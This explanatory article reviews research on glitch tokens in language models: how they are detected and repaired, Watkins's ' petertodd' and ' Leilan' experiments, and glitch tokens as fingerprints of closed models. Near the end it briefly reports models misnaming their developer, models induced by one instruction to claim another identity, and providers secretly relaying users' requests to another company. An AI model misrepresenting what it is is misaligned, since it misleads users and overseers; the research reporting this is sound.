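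The outputs also suggest that GPT-3 had seen some of the tokens. Rumbelow and Watkins found that when ChatGPT had to repeat a long glitch token containing a shorter one, it sometimes wrote the beginning correctly and stopped where the shorter one began. Answers from davinci-instruct-beta included "clone my clone" and '"Buyable" is a word', which look like the openings of 'cloneembedreportprint' and 'BuyableInstoreAndOnline'. Because the input doesn't include a token's spelling, a model that knows how 'cloneembedreportprint' begins must have learned it from text, perhaps where the string was split into different tokens. "Under-trained" is therefore a safer description of most glitch tokens than "untrained".

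### Why "distribute", and why an insult

The vectors help predict which tokens a model will fail to repeat, but they don't determine what it will write instead. If GPT-3 had separate input and output embeddings, and a token's input embedding had shrunk nearly to zero, the model should have processed the prompt almost as if the token were missing. That is close to what happened when ChatGPT read "What is 龍喚士?" as "What is?"

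"Distribute" is harder to explain this way, because two models connected the same unrelated meaning with ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. The token's embedding must have had enough length and a clear enough direction to resemble something. That direction could have come from the random starting values or from a few chance occurrences in the training text. Either would make the choice of "distribute" arbitrary, but models tuned from the same base model could easily share it. Testing this would require comparing the token's embedding with that of " distribute" in GPT-3, and OpenAI never released the model's weights.

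The insult from 'StreamerBot' is even less well understood. The gradient argument doesn't explain why one under-trained token would produce an insult and another a mention of a banana. The same prompt also often produced a polite evasion, so a full explanation would have to cover the instruction tuning and the nearly equal probabilities of different continuations, as well as the token's vector.

Examining the open models did not help explain ' newcom' either. Rumbelow and Watkins listed the nearest neighbours of ' newcom', 'senal' and 'slaught' in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Many of these neighbours were glitch tokens, but glitch tokens also appeared near almost all the other tokens they checked.

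## Defining, finding and repairing glitch tokens by behaviour

Land and Bartolo looked for tokens that the model had barely been trained on. Other researchers call a token a glitch token if the model fails a simple task with it. This definition needs no theory of the cause, and it works on closed models, whose vectors outsiders can't inspect. But the number of glitch tokens then depends on the task, and published figures range from a fraction of a percent of the vocabulary to almost a fifth.

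### From one task to three

Rumbelow and Watkins's sweep asked models only to repeat a string. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) added two tasks, spelling the string with hyphens and counting its characters. For the token 'Hello', the right answers are 'Hello', 'H-e-l-l-o' and 5. Each prompt included three worked examples and the opening words of the answer, such as "Of course! Here is the repeated string", to make the model less likely to misunderstand or refuse. A token counted as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks.

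Unlike repetition, the new tasks of spelling a token and counting its characters require the model to have learned the token's spelling from other text. A model that knows nothing about a token's letters can therefore still repeat it, but may struggle to spell it.

Li and colleagues ran the tasks at temperature 0 on seven models, including GPT-4. The models used three vocabularies with 182,517 entries in total, of which 7,895 were glitch tokens. The definition is supposed to exclude refusals on safety grounds, but one of the published examples is a derogatory word that GPT-4 declined to repeat. GPT-4 presumably declined because it recognised the word, so this isn't a failure to handle the token.

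### Types of token and types of failure

Li and colleagues sorted the glitch tokens into five types by appearance. The table shows how common each type was among the glitch tokens of three of the models.

| Type of token | Example | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined words | 'ByPrimaryKey' | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| Letters that form no word | 'davidjl' | 26% | 6% | 27% |
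| No letters | ')((((' | 36% | 48% | 5% |
| Letters and other characters | '\GeneratedValue' | 17% | 35% | 2% |
| Characters outside basic Latin | 'réalis' | 13% | 8% | 46% |

The types of glitch token reflect the contents of the vocabularies more than the causes of the glitches. For example, a vocabulary with many scraps of code will have many glitch tokens that look like code.

The sorting of wrong answers is more informative, because Rumbelow and Watkins never said how often each kind occurred. Li and colleagues distinguished spelling mistakes, refusals, unrelated answers, repetitions of the question and random characters. Unrelated answers such as "distribute", the kind that made glitch tokens famous, made up only about 10% of text-davinci-003's failures in the repetition task and less than 1% of GPT-4's. Random characters were the most common kind in both models, at 53% for text-davinci-003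 and 72% for GPT-4, but this category covers only tokens without letters, so its share partly reflects the mix of tokens.

Models with the same vocabulary often failed on different tokens. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had 1,827 glitch tokens in common, or 65% of those found in either model. For the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, the overlap was only 34%. So it makes little sense to call a string a glitch token without naming the model.

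### Faster searches

Testing every token took Li and colleagues roughly four to eleven hours per model. They noticed that glitch tokens tend to have neighbouring embeddings, so they wrote a program, GlitchHunter, that tests only a sample of tokens. It links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours, divides the resulting network into clusters and tests about 5% of the tokens in each cluster. It drops the clusters in which every sampled token passed, builds a new network from the remaining tokens and repeats the process. When no more clusters drop out, it lists the remaining tokens as glitch tokens.

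On average across eight open models, 99.44% of the tokens on the list were glitch tokens (the precision), and the list contained 63.20% of the model's glitch tokens (the recall). The recall may not be very reliable. The published figures imply that GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL had exactly 349 glitch tokens each, although GPT-2 XL had copied more than twice as many of Rumbelow and Watkins's strings. They also imply that a random half of the vocabulary contained only about 39% of the glitch tokens, when 50% would be expected.

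*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) used values from inside the network to find glitch tokens. It gave the model a repetition prompt for each token in a random 10% of the vocabulary. As the model read each prompt, the program recorded attention values, which show how much the model draws on each earlier token, and values from the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. It compressed these to 75 numbers per token and trained a classifier to separate glitch tokens from normal ones. It then applied the classifier to the rest of the vocabulary and tested every flagged token with the repetition prompt. In Llama-2-7B-chat, glitch tokens differed most from normal tokens in layers 19 to 31, near the output.

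Averaged over five models, GlitchProber found 64% of the glitch tokens in an hour and a half, while GlitchHunter found 27% in almost eight hours. GlitchProber's precision was 100%, but only because its last step repeats the test that defines a glitch token. The GlitchProber paper gives F1, a score that combines precision and recall, as 0.86 in the abstract and 0.78 in the results. Only 0.78 matches the precision and recall it reports.

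GlitchHunter's recall on Llama-2-7B-chat was 65% in Li and colleagues' original paper but 30% in Zhang and colleagues' GlitchProber paper. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two teams counted glitch tokens. Zhang and colleagues found 6,425 in this model, while Li and colleagues' recall figures imply only about 2,300. Zhang and colleagues used just one of the three tasks, which should have lowered their count. But their prompt had no worked examples, and this change in wording may have nearly tripled the count.

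Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain about what to write next. Their measure is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token i. With two equally likely continuations, H is 1 bit. If one of them has a probability of 99%, H is only 0.08 bits. The program uses gradients to guide a local search for tokens with high entropy, which saves it from testing the whole vocabulary. On ten models from five families, Wu and colleagues report better accuracy with fewer queries than earlier methods.

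A search for high entropy could miss a token that a model confidently gets wrong, because confident answers have low entropy. ChatGPT, for example, reliably repeated ' TheNitromeFan' as "182".

### How many tokens count

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) turned the three tasks into a test called GlitchQuiz, with more varied prompts. For the GlitchPatch paper, Tang and colleagues tested ten models on the three tasks, using every token in each model's vocabulary. Each model failed at least one task on between 11.86% and 19.50% of its tokens. The table shows how the number of glitch tokens in four of these models changes with the definition.

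| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 (6.8%) | 23,706 (9.5%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 (7.8%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 15,878 (12.4%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,579 (12.9%) | 22,026 (17.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 3,058 (9.6%) | 4,400 (13.8%) | 6,240 (19.5%) |

Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens as under-trained in Llama 3 8B, or 0.43% of its vocabulary, which is the same size as Llama-3.1-8B's. The three-task count is about 40 times higher.

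Language models also miscount the letters in ordinary words, so failing the counting task may not show that a token is a glitch token. Tang and colleagues reply that the models passed this task on at least 80–88% of each vocabulary, so the failures are mostly specific to certain tokens. But the same pattern could appear if a model counted well in short tokens and badly in long ones, even if training had covered all of them well.

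The two Llama models offer some evidence on this because they share a vocabulary. On 5,447 tokens, the smaller model failed only the counting task. For the larger model, the number was 2,390, a fall of 56%, while repetition failures fell by only 14%. Many of the counting failures therefore probably reflect how well the model can count, while repetition failures probably depend more on the token.

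Leaving out the counting task doesn't settle the disagreement, though. It removes 15% to 29% of the glitch tokens across the ten models. Even with repetition as the only task, Llama-3.1-8B has 21 times as many glitch tokens as Land and Bartolo counted for Llama 3 8B.

Much of this gap probably comes from different standards for failure. Tang and colleagues required an exact copy in a single answer, while Land and Bartolo used their strict 1% threshold and tested only a small part of the vocabulary. If a model gave the correct token a probability of 30% and a variant with different spacing 40%, the token would fail Tang and colleagues' test but pass Land and Bartolo's. Rumbelow and Watkins had also cut their list from a few thousand tokens to 374 by requiring a second model to fail as well.

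There is also direct evidence that many tokens that fail these tests are common. Li and colleagues found that their glitch tokens made up over 2% of the text, on average, in three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. For Vicuna-13B, a chatbot based on Llama, they made up 3.9% of the largest collection. These tokens were about 5% of the model's vocabulary, so they occurred nearly as often as the average token. A few very common tokens could account for much of this, but barely trained tokens should be much rarer.

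The three-task test therefore seems to flag both neglected tokens and well-trained ones that a model has trouble spelling, counting or copying exactly. Nobody has measured how large each group is. Running the test on OLMo and comparing the results with the token counts in its training data would be a good way to find out.

### Deleting a merge

Repairs can help identify the cause. If researchers change one thing and the model then handles the same text correctly, what they changed must have contributed to the failure.

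The simplest repair is to delete the merge that creates the glitch token, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller pieces. When Tang and colleagues did this for all the glitch tokens at once in each of two models, it fixed 36.82% of them in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B. But in Llama, going by their percentages, it repaired about 8,100 tokens and broke about 10,300 normal ones, so the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%.

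The damage came from merges that build on other merges. In Qwen's vocabulary, 'rastructure' is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build 'Infrastructure', which works normally. Without the merge for 'rastructure', the tokenizer splits 'Infrastructure' into three pieces, and the model then fails the tests on that word. So the model can also fail because a word is split in an unusual way, even if training covered the word's usual token well.

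Splitting the tokens further did not help consistently. Deleting two levels of merges raised Qwen's repair rate to 44.23% but lowered Llama's to 33.14%. Deleting a third level raised Llama's rate and lowered Qwen's.

Tang and colleagues also tried splitting a glitch token only where it was the tokenizer's final choice, which leaves 'Infrastructure' unchanged. This avoided the damage, but on three models it fixed only 38–44% of the glitch tokens. In the other cases the model failed even without the suspect token, either because it also handled the pieces badly or because the token had not been the main problem.

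### Searching for better pieces

GlitchPatch looks for the best split for each glitch token separately. If 'hugs' were a glitch token in the toy vocabulary from the first section, the program could split it into hug·s, h·ug·s or h·u·g·s. It chooses among these splits in five steps.

1. It lists every way to build the string from tokens that passed all three tasks. The pieces don't have to come from the string's own merge history, so they can include splits that the tokenizer would never produce.
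2. It ranks the options with a cheap score, for which lower is better. The score adds up the failure rates of the pieces, half the failure rates of neighbouring pairs, and 0.02 for each extra token. If 'hug' failed one of three trial prompts, and so did the pair 'hug' and 's', while 's' failed none, then hug·s would score 0.33 + 0.17 + 0.02 = 0.52. If none of the single letters or their pairs failed, h·u·g·s would score only 0.06 and rank higher.
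3. It tries the best eight options in complete prompts. Each option must pass one repetition, one spelling and one counting test. It then gets twelve more tests, which determine its utility.
4. It takes the option with the highest utility, provided that this is above 0.05, and checks it with four new prompts. If any of these fails, the program keeps the original token.
5. When a user's text contains the glitch token, the program replaces that token's number with those of the chosen pieces. All other tokens stay the same.

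The utility in step 3 is

U = fixed/12 − 2 × broken/passed − 0.02 × added/8

where "fixed" is the number of tests that now succeed, "broken" the number that now fail, "passed" the number that the original token passed, and "added" the number of extra tokens. Suppose the original token passed four of the twelve tests. A replacement that fixes the other eight but breaks one, and adds one token, has a utility of 0.67 − 0.50 − 0.0025 ≈ 0.16, which is enough. If it broke two, the utility would be about −0.34 and the program would reject it, although it would pass ten tests instead of four.

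Across the ten models, GlitchPatch repaired 80.50% to 91.04% of the glitch tokens, averaging 85.10%. It broke no normal tokens because it never replaces them. Tang and colleagues also tested it on five models with more realistic tasks, such as copying a whole sentence or completing code that contained a glitch token. Accuracy on these tasks rose from 45.2% to 67.8%.

### What a successful repair implies

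The repair changes only the token numbers and leaves the model, the request and the text the same. A successful repair therefore shows that the model failed because it received the string as that particular token, not because of the string itself. The nonsense strings in Rumbelow and Watkins's copying test ruled out that second explanation in much the same way.

However, a successful repair doesn't show that the token was under-trained. Splitting a word gives the model more information about its length, which would probably help with a well-trained token too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the repair worked for about 90% of the tokens that had failed only the counting task, compared with 82% of those that had failed repetition.

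Choosing among more options also raises the success rate. GlitchPatch repaired 71.83% of glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B when it tried only the top-ranked option in full prompts, and 87.50% when it tried eight. The rate was 85.4% for tokens with one to three possible replacements and 98.7% for those with more than 50. The final tests use new wording, which guards against replacements that happen to work only with particular prompts, but they measure the same three skills that the search selected for.

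A success also can't show whether the token's embedding or its unembedding was at fault. The scoring compares only the text, so the model can write the string in pieces, just as it reads it, without using either vector.

The failures have several causes, which Tang and colleagues broke down for Qwen3.8-27B's 29,451 glitch tokens.

| Outcome | Share of glitch tokens |
|---|---|
| Repaired | 87.5% |
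| No possible replacement | 5.0% |
| Best replacement not useful enough | about 5.6% |
| Replacement chosen, but failed the final tests | about 1.7% |
| Replacement failed the four new prompts | about 0.1% |
| Original token passed none of the twelve tests | about 0.1% |

The tokens with no possible replacement are mostly single bytes and very short strings. The program never changed their input, so they provide no evidence about the cause. Where the program found possible replacements but none helped enough, the model may be bad at the task or at handling those pieces.

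The last row contains only about 30 tokens. GlitchPatch can't repair them because its formula divides by the number of tests the original token passed, which for these tokens is zero. They fail more completely than any others in the vocabulary, so they may be the most like ' SolidGoldMagikarp'. Nearly all the other glitch tokens could pass at least one of the twelve tests without repair, though some of the tests were yes-or-no questions that a model could guess.

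### Changing the model instead

Three other methods change what happens inside the model. Tang and colleagues compared them with GlitchPatch on the same ten models.

| Method | What it changes | Average repaired | Added response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations in later layers | 24.63% | about 9% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.39% | none |
| GlitchCleaner | A small trained branch added to the model | 70.73% | about 1% |
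| GlitchPatch | The token numbers in the input | 85.10% | under 0.1% |

The older methods did better in their own papers. Zhang and colleagues reported an average of 50.06% for GlitchProber on five models, and *GlitchCleaner* (Fan, Li and Li, 2026) reported 86.88%. The figures aren't directly comparable because the models differed and GlitchProber's figure covers only repetition failures. The lower results for these methods also come from a team that was testing them against its own.

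GlitchEdit is the most direct test of the vector-based explanation. It mixes the glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours, trying different proportions until the model behaves better. In an untied model, success suggests that the embedding caused the problem, because the edit leaves the unembedding unchanged. A tied model uses the same vectors for both, so success there doesn't show which was responsible.

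GlitchCleaner leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small extra branch, which adds less than 0.1% to the model's parameters. A gate switches the branch on only for certain inputs. Because the branch can learn to correct many kinds of errors, its success is weak evidence of what caused them.

Ordinary fine-tuning is riskier. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 3,000 repetition exercises, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%. Guessing would give about 25%. GlitchProber lowered the score only to 41.7%.

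GlitchProber's repairs also suggest that the model has enough information to identify a glitch token. The method finds neurons that are active for more than 99% of the normal tokens in a sample, and neurons that are active for none of them. When the model reads a glitch token, GlitchProber adds a constant to the usually active neurons and divides the values of the usually silent ones by another constant. These constants are the same for every glitch token, so they contain no information about which token the model is reading. When the model then repeats the token correctly, that information must already have been there, which would be hard to explain if training had left the token's embedding close to zero.

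## The ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' outputs

Two of GPT-3's glitch tokens, ' petertodd' and ' Leilan', seemed to carry far more meaning than the others. Completions about ' petertodd' were full of tyrants, demons and decay, and those about ' Leilan' repeatedly portrayed her as a goddess.

Watkins noticed the first effect while trying small changes to his repetition prompt at temperature 0. When he wrote "Please repeat the string ' petertodd' back to me immediately!", davinci-instruct-beta spelled out, letter by letter, "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" About half the time it wrote a long run of n's instead. The prompt produced nothing noteworthy with any other glitch token. One striking answer is weak evidence, because by then he had tried dozens of tokens in many wordings.

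Watkins's later work is stronger evidence because he ran fixed prompts many times and counted the results. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, Watkins (2023) typically collected 250 completions per prompt at temperature 0.7, using the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned models davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003.

### Villains in one model, sages in another

One series of prompts asked which character from a well-known story or set of symbols was most closely related to ' petertodd'.

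| Setting | Top answers from davinci-instruct-beta (of 250) | Top answer from text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| The Bible | Satan 75, Judas Iscariot 22 | Melchizedek |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort 89, Dumbledore 25 | Snape |
| Shakespeare | Iago 78, Macbeth 20 | Prospero |
| Star Wars | Darth Sidious 93, Jar Jar Binks 40 | C-3PO |
| Star Trek | Q 131, the Borg 11 | Data |
| Tarot cards | The Tower 142, the Devil 35 | The Hermit |

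In the Bible list, Satan, the Devil, Lucifer and the Antichrist account for 112 of the 250 answers. The apostle Peter is not among the eleven names Watkins gives, although the letters in "petertodd" might well bring him to mind for anyone who could see them. The model seems to have responded to something other than the spelling.

Other lists were less sinister. The most common figure from Greek mythology was Prometheus, who stole fire for humanity, and the Hindu list began with Shiva, Vishnu and Brahma, three of the best-known gods. Watkins gives no counts for an ordinary name in these prompts, so it is unclear how many villains the model would have named without the glitch token.

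Text-davinci-003 mostly chose wise or solitary figures, so the token's association with villains was not stable across models. When asked what ' petertodd' was the archetype of, the two older models answered "the anti-hero" and text-davinci-003 answered "the hero". Watkins attributed the reversal to the later model's training on human ratings of its answers.

The prompt's wording also mattered within a single model. When he asked davinci-instruct-beta what it could tell him about the string ' petertodd', it often seemed to describe some other word, such as "nanometre", "neutrino" or "minutemen". These words had no common theme, though many began with n. When he asked "So what's the deal with" the token, the answers were more often about an antagonist, a tyrant, entitlement or neoliberalism. If the model treated the token as something like "antagonist" in certain contexts, that one misreading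 could produce Satan, Voldemort and Iago, and the lists would be one finding repeated in several settings.

### The same question with another name

The best evidence that the token has an effect comes from three prompts in which Watkins changed only the name. He used "petertogg", an invented name that the tokenizer splits into smaller pieces, and ' gmaxwell', another glitch token that is also a Bitcoin developer's username. All the completions in the table are from text-davinci-003.

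| Prompt and what Watkins counted | ' petertodd' | "petertogg" | ' gmaxwell' |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tell me something reassuring about…": a powerful AI system | about 15% | 0% | 0% |
| "What do you get when you cross… with language?": AI | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| "…to steer human civilisation?": AI or algorithms | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |
| The same prompt: Ultron, a robot villain from Marvel comics | almost 25% | 0% | 0% |

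The differences between the names are much too large to be due to chance, which with 250 completions would typically move a share of 35% by no more than six percentage points either way. The prompts cannot explain the differences either, since the wording was the same for each name. Watkins decided to count references to AI after noticing them in earlier outputs, but that choice would not make such references ten times as common for one name as for another.

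The ' Leilan' token was also linked to AI. When Watkins asked text-davinci-003 what kind of technology it associated with ' Leilan', 62% of 250 completions mentioned AI, though the question itself mentioned technology. In davinci-instruct-beta, only 3.2% of completions mentioned AI or robotics.

Watkins also tested whether the token had dropped out of the prompt. ChatGPT had once responded to a request for a poem about ' petertodd' with a poem about itself, as if the request had named no subject. But when he replaced the token with a gap or empty quotation marks, ChatGPT did not write a poem about itself.

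### How ' petertodd' became ' Leilan'

Text-davinci-003 usually omitted ' petertodd' from its responses. Of 2,000 responses to a request for a poem about ' petertodd', 1,042 mentioned ' Leilan', 488 ' Pyrrha', 485 ' Skydragon' and 168 ' Tsukuyomi', while only 12 mentioned ' petertodd'. Sometimes the model introduced a poem as being about Skydragon and then wrote one praising Leilan.

Shortly before OpenAI withdrew the model, Watkins tested this substitution more systematically. As he describes in *′ petertodd’’s last stand*, he combined 96 ways of making the request with 48 kinds of text, from psalms to lightbulb jokes, to produce 4,608 prompts. Each ended with words such as "here is a poem about". For each prompt, he recorded the model's five most likely next tokens.

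On average, ' Skydragon' and ' Leilan' each scored about 0.22 and ' Pyrrha' 0.11. Watkins calculated these scores as if the five candidates were the only possible ones, so they overstate the true probabilities. The model replaced ' petertodd' across very different prompts, but the wording influenced which character took its place. A beautiful psalm was typically about Leilan, a futuristic blurb about Skydragon, and a warning meant to help with "evil plans for world domination" about Ultron.

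To find out what ' Leilan' meant to the models, Watkins had each of them complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times.

| Theme | text-davinci-003 | davinci-instruct-beta | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 93% | 67% | 43% |
| Motherhood | 66% | 58% | 32% |
| Fertility | 87% | 16% | 8% |
| Mesopotamia | 87% | 1% | 6% |
| War | 26% | 6% | 15% |
| The Moon | 8% | 10% | 3% |

Leilan appears as a goddess and mother in answers from all three models, but references to Mesopotamia are common in only one model's answers. The Moon is rarely mentioned in these answers, although the models' poems often made Leilan a moon goddess. The word "archetype" in the prompt probably makes mythological answers more likely, and the post reports no counts for another unfamiliar female name for comparison.

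### Traces of real text

Some of the content, such as the references to Bitcoin, probably came from text about the developer Peter Todd in GPT-3's training data. ChatGPT's vocabulary apparently changed in February 2023, so that ' petertodd' was split into several tokens. ChatGPT then stopped writing mystical poems about the string and wrote poems praising the developer instead. As with 'rawdownload', this suggests that the single token caused the earlier outputs, though the model may have changed in other ways too.

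The developer's online reputation may explain some of the hostility. Watkins thought the large amount of trolling in GPT-3's training text had shaped the outputs. But ' gmaxwell', which has a similar origin, mainly led text-davinci-003 to write about cryptocurrency and technology, and Ultron did not appear.

The game Puzzle & Dragons portrays Leilan as a winged woman with flaming swords and associates her with fire, not with the Moon or motherhood. Watkins found two fan-fiction stories from 2015 in which she fights Satan. Leilan is also part of the name of Tell Leilan, the site of an ancient Mesopotamian city in Syria. Writing about the site could have put the token near the name of the goddess Ishtar, also known as Inanna. This would explain why text-davinci-003 once called Leilan the patron goddess of Uruk, which was Inanna's role. This is plausible, but OpenAI has not released the training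 text that could confirm it.

### A vector that lands near a theme

Watkins favoured another explanation, which he called "admittedly vague". He suggested that GPT-3 had learned directions in its embedding space for two archetypes from Carl Jung's psychology, one a mix of the Shadow and the Trickster and the other the Great Mother. In his view, the under-trained vectors of ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' happened to line up with these directions.

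He compared the tokens to steering vectors. In 2023 Alex Turner and colleagues had shown that adding a vector built from a word such as "wedding" to GPT-2 XL's internal activations could turn unrelated text towards weddings. A badly placed embedding might push a story towards cruelty or kindness in the same way.

Watkins had some evidence that embeddings contain such directions. He and Joseph Bloom trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a direction separating one group of vectors from another. On GPT-J's embeddings, the probes identified a token's first letter with over 97% accuracy. But Watkins also found it easy to train probes that sorted tokens by the Tarot card GPT-4 associated with them. If researchers can find a direction for almost any grouping, finding one for an archetype would not show that the model uses it.

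Among more than a hundred glitch tokens, a few might have vectors close to a dramatic theme by chance. This simpler version of the explanation needs no archetypes, and it would fit both the contrast between ' petertodd' and "petertogg" and the changes of character between models that process the same vector differently. Confirming it would require GPT-3's embeddings.

### How much the prompt supplied

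A reader shared three versions of the "coded language" prompt in the comments on Rumbelow and Watkins's second post. In the first version, a being had invented the language to express its internal state and objectives. The output from text-davinci-003 described this being as probably ambitious and possibly seeking power.

The second version of the prompt changed "a being" to "something" and produced the "powerful being" answer. The same prompt gave much the same grand answer with the tokens left out, so the tone did not have to come from a message in the tokens. The third version said only that the tokens might be a coded internal language, and the model translated a string of control characters as "The time has come to activate the plan."

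The control does not rule out an effect from the tokens. With the list in the prompt, the model worked several of them, such as 'externalActionCode', into its sentence. That answer was also more boastful, but with one reported answer per version, the difference could be chance. The reader reported no control for the third prompt, which was the least leading and got the most sinister reply. The result also does not undermine the comparison with "petertogg", which used the same question for each name.

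Some of Watkins's other prompts were at least as suggestive. He began one interview with "In conversation with the deity ' petertodd'". In another experiment, davinci generated the description "a self-modifying loop" for the token. He liked this phrase and included it in his next prompt, which reliably produced extreme and malevolent text.

For his interviews with ' Leilan', he wrote an introduction saying that she had emerged inside an AI model and that prompts with her name often produced lunar goddesses and compassion. GPT-4 asked most of the questions, partly so that nobody could accuse a human interviewer of leading the model, but the introduction had already described the character GPT-3 was to play.

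Watkins ran the same program with GPT-3.5 models, which split text into different tokens, and reported that the character "noticeably disintegrated". This is some evidence that the token helped keep the character consistent, but it is weak because the models differed in more than their vocabulary and he relied on his own reading of the transcripts.

### Which outputs people remember

The interviews came to more than 6,000 pages, far more than Watkins ever expected to read. He noted himself that choosing passages from so much text could make the character look more coherent than it was. He also published 400 poems about ' petertodd' without editing or selection, which lets readers check whether the bleak ones are typical.

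His counts are often less dramatic than the examples. He describes a quest to conquer or destroy as the dominant theme in davinci-instruct-beta's completions of "This is the tale of petertodd and", but it occurs in slightly under 20% of the 250 completions. At temperature 0, davinci continued the same prompt with ' petertodd' saving the world.

The supposed link to entropy has less support. Watkins lists examples from several prompts but does not say how often any of them produced the word. One example is a story idea ChatGPT gave when he asked it about an "absorptive capacity maximizer", a phrase from an earlier output.

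Watkins found antagonism between the two tokens mainly in davinci and davinci-instruct-beta. In text-davinci-003, the two characters were often allies. Later accounts sometimes omit these differences between models. Religion Watch's *Self-generated spirituality by AI?*, for example, calls the antagonism a regular feature of ChatGPT.

### Definitions of points that match no token

Watkins later found that GPT-J would readily define vectors that don't correspond to any token. Its weights are public, so he could bypass the tokenizer and put any vector where a token's embedding would go. In *Mapping the semantic void* he calls these vectors "nokens". According to *Mapping the semantic void III*, he sampled 100 nokens at each of several distances from the centroid and asked the model for a typical definition of each.

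| Distance from centroid | Recurring definitions at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Always "a person who is not a member of a group" |
| Around 1 | Membership of groups, power and authority, states of being |
| Beyond 1 | Religious groups, royalty, holes; animals from about 1.2, plants from about 2.4 |
| About 2 to 200 | Small, round, flat or yellowish-white things |

*Mapping the semantic void II* reports that 95% of GPT-J's real tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. Several glitch tokens, including ' SolidGoldMagikarp', are about 0.06 away, well inside the region where GPT-J gives a single definition. A model can therefore produce a fluent, repeatable definition for a vector it has learned nothing about. This supports the simpler vector explanation, although GPT-J's definitions were much blander than GPT-3's stories.

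The layers look less mysterious when one considers the directions of the vectors. GPT-J's centroid is about 1.7 from the origin, so a point less than 0.5 away from it differs in direction by at most 17 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the centroid. The cosine similarity between the centroid and a random point at distance r from it is therefore approximately

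1.7 / √(1.7² + r²)

This is 0.86 at distance 1, 0.17 at distance 10 and 0.02 at distance 100. Moving outwards gradually replaces a direction that all the points share with a random one. Readers also pointed to layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before a layer uses it, making direction matter more than length. Neither point explains why the definitions feature royalty and holes, and Watkins found none of the explanations satisfactory.

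*What's up with all the non-Mormons?* extended the test to fifteen other open base models from four families. Many gave the same oddly specific definitions. Models that start from different random values don't share a coordinate system, so the similarity is more likely to come from the wording of the request and the kinds of text they all learned from. With nothing between the quotation marks, GPT-J gives the definition "A person who is a member of a group." As with the coded language, much of the answer comes from the rest of the prompt.

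### After the withdrawal of GPT-3

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models in January 2024, which left these questions about ' petertodd' and ' Leilan' largely unresolved. Researchers can still count the themes in Watkins's archived completions again, ideally without knowing which token each completion came from, but they can't run the missing controls, such as the Bible prompt with an ordinary surname.

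The outputs had become difficult to reproduce exactly even earlier. By late 2023, the prompt with "immediately" no longer produced the complaint about a world of madness. Davinci-instruct-beta instead began with "NOTHING IS FAIR" and then fell into a loop.

GPT-2 and GPT-J are poor substitutes because, according to Watkins, they don't show the effects reliably. Newer OpenAI models use vocabularies without ' petertodd'. Watkins asked OpenAI to restore limited access for researchers and to release GPT-3's embeddings. With the embeddings, anyone could measure whether ' petertodd' lies unusually close to words such as ' antagonists' without running the model.

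## Glitch tokens as evidence about closed models

Companies that keep a model's weights and training text secret often publish its tokenizer so that customers can estimate what a request will cost. Anyone can then look up which strings have their own tokens and test how the model handles them. Researchers now know roughly why models mishandle glitch tokens, so they can use these failures as evidence about which model they are testing and what text its developer collected.

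### Which model is answering

Asking a model for its name isn't a reliable way to identify it. Świstak (2026) asked many models in *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?*, a Polish guide to recognising language models. Most named the right developer, but Qwen-2.5-72B said it was Claude, and LongCat-2.0 said it was Google's Gemini. With a one-line instruction, Świstak got several models to introduce themselves as "super-llm". Identifying models matters in practice because developers sometimes test new ones under false names. Świstak also mentions Chinese providers that passed their users' requests on to Anthropic without telling the users or Anthropic.

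In February 2023 a LessWrong user tried glitch tokens instead, asking OpenAI's instruction-tuned models to repeat ' SolidGoldMagikarp' and noting a token that each one strongly favoured in its answer. The user then checked the probability of that token in five base models given the same prompt. If the odd answers depended on the glitch token's random starting vector, a tuned model should share them with the base model it came from.

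| Tuned model | Favoured token | Highest probability in a base model | Second highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 'dis' (99.99%) | code-davinci-002, 32.0% | davinci, 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | 'dist' (99.8%) | code-davinci-002, 32.7% | ada, 0.06% |
| text-curie-001 | 'Go' (11.9%) | curie, 2.8% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| text-babbage-001 | 'An' (65.2%) | babbage, 0.46% | code-davinci-002, 0.19% |
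| text-ada-001 | 'Re' (24.4%) | ada, 0.30% | davinci, 0.20% |
| text-davinci-001 | 'inc' (67.2%) | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.007% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 'e' (22.8%) | babbage, 0.07% | davinci, 0.06% |

The first three matches are very clear. Code-davinci-002 was almost evenly split between "disperse" and "distribute", and its two descendants each settled on one of them. ChatGPT, which came from the same base model, also output "distribute".

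The other matches are much weaker than they look. Babbage assigned 'An' about 2.5 times the probability that the next base model did, which seems to identify babbage as the source of text-babbage-001. But babbage led by the same factor on 'inc', and nobody thinks that text-davinci-001 came from babbage. The models' names also revealed most of the right answers in advance. Identifying an unknown model would require knowing how often the method produces a false match, and seven models are too few to measure that.

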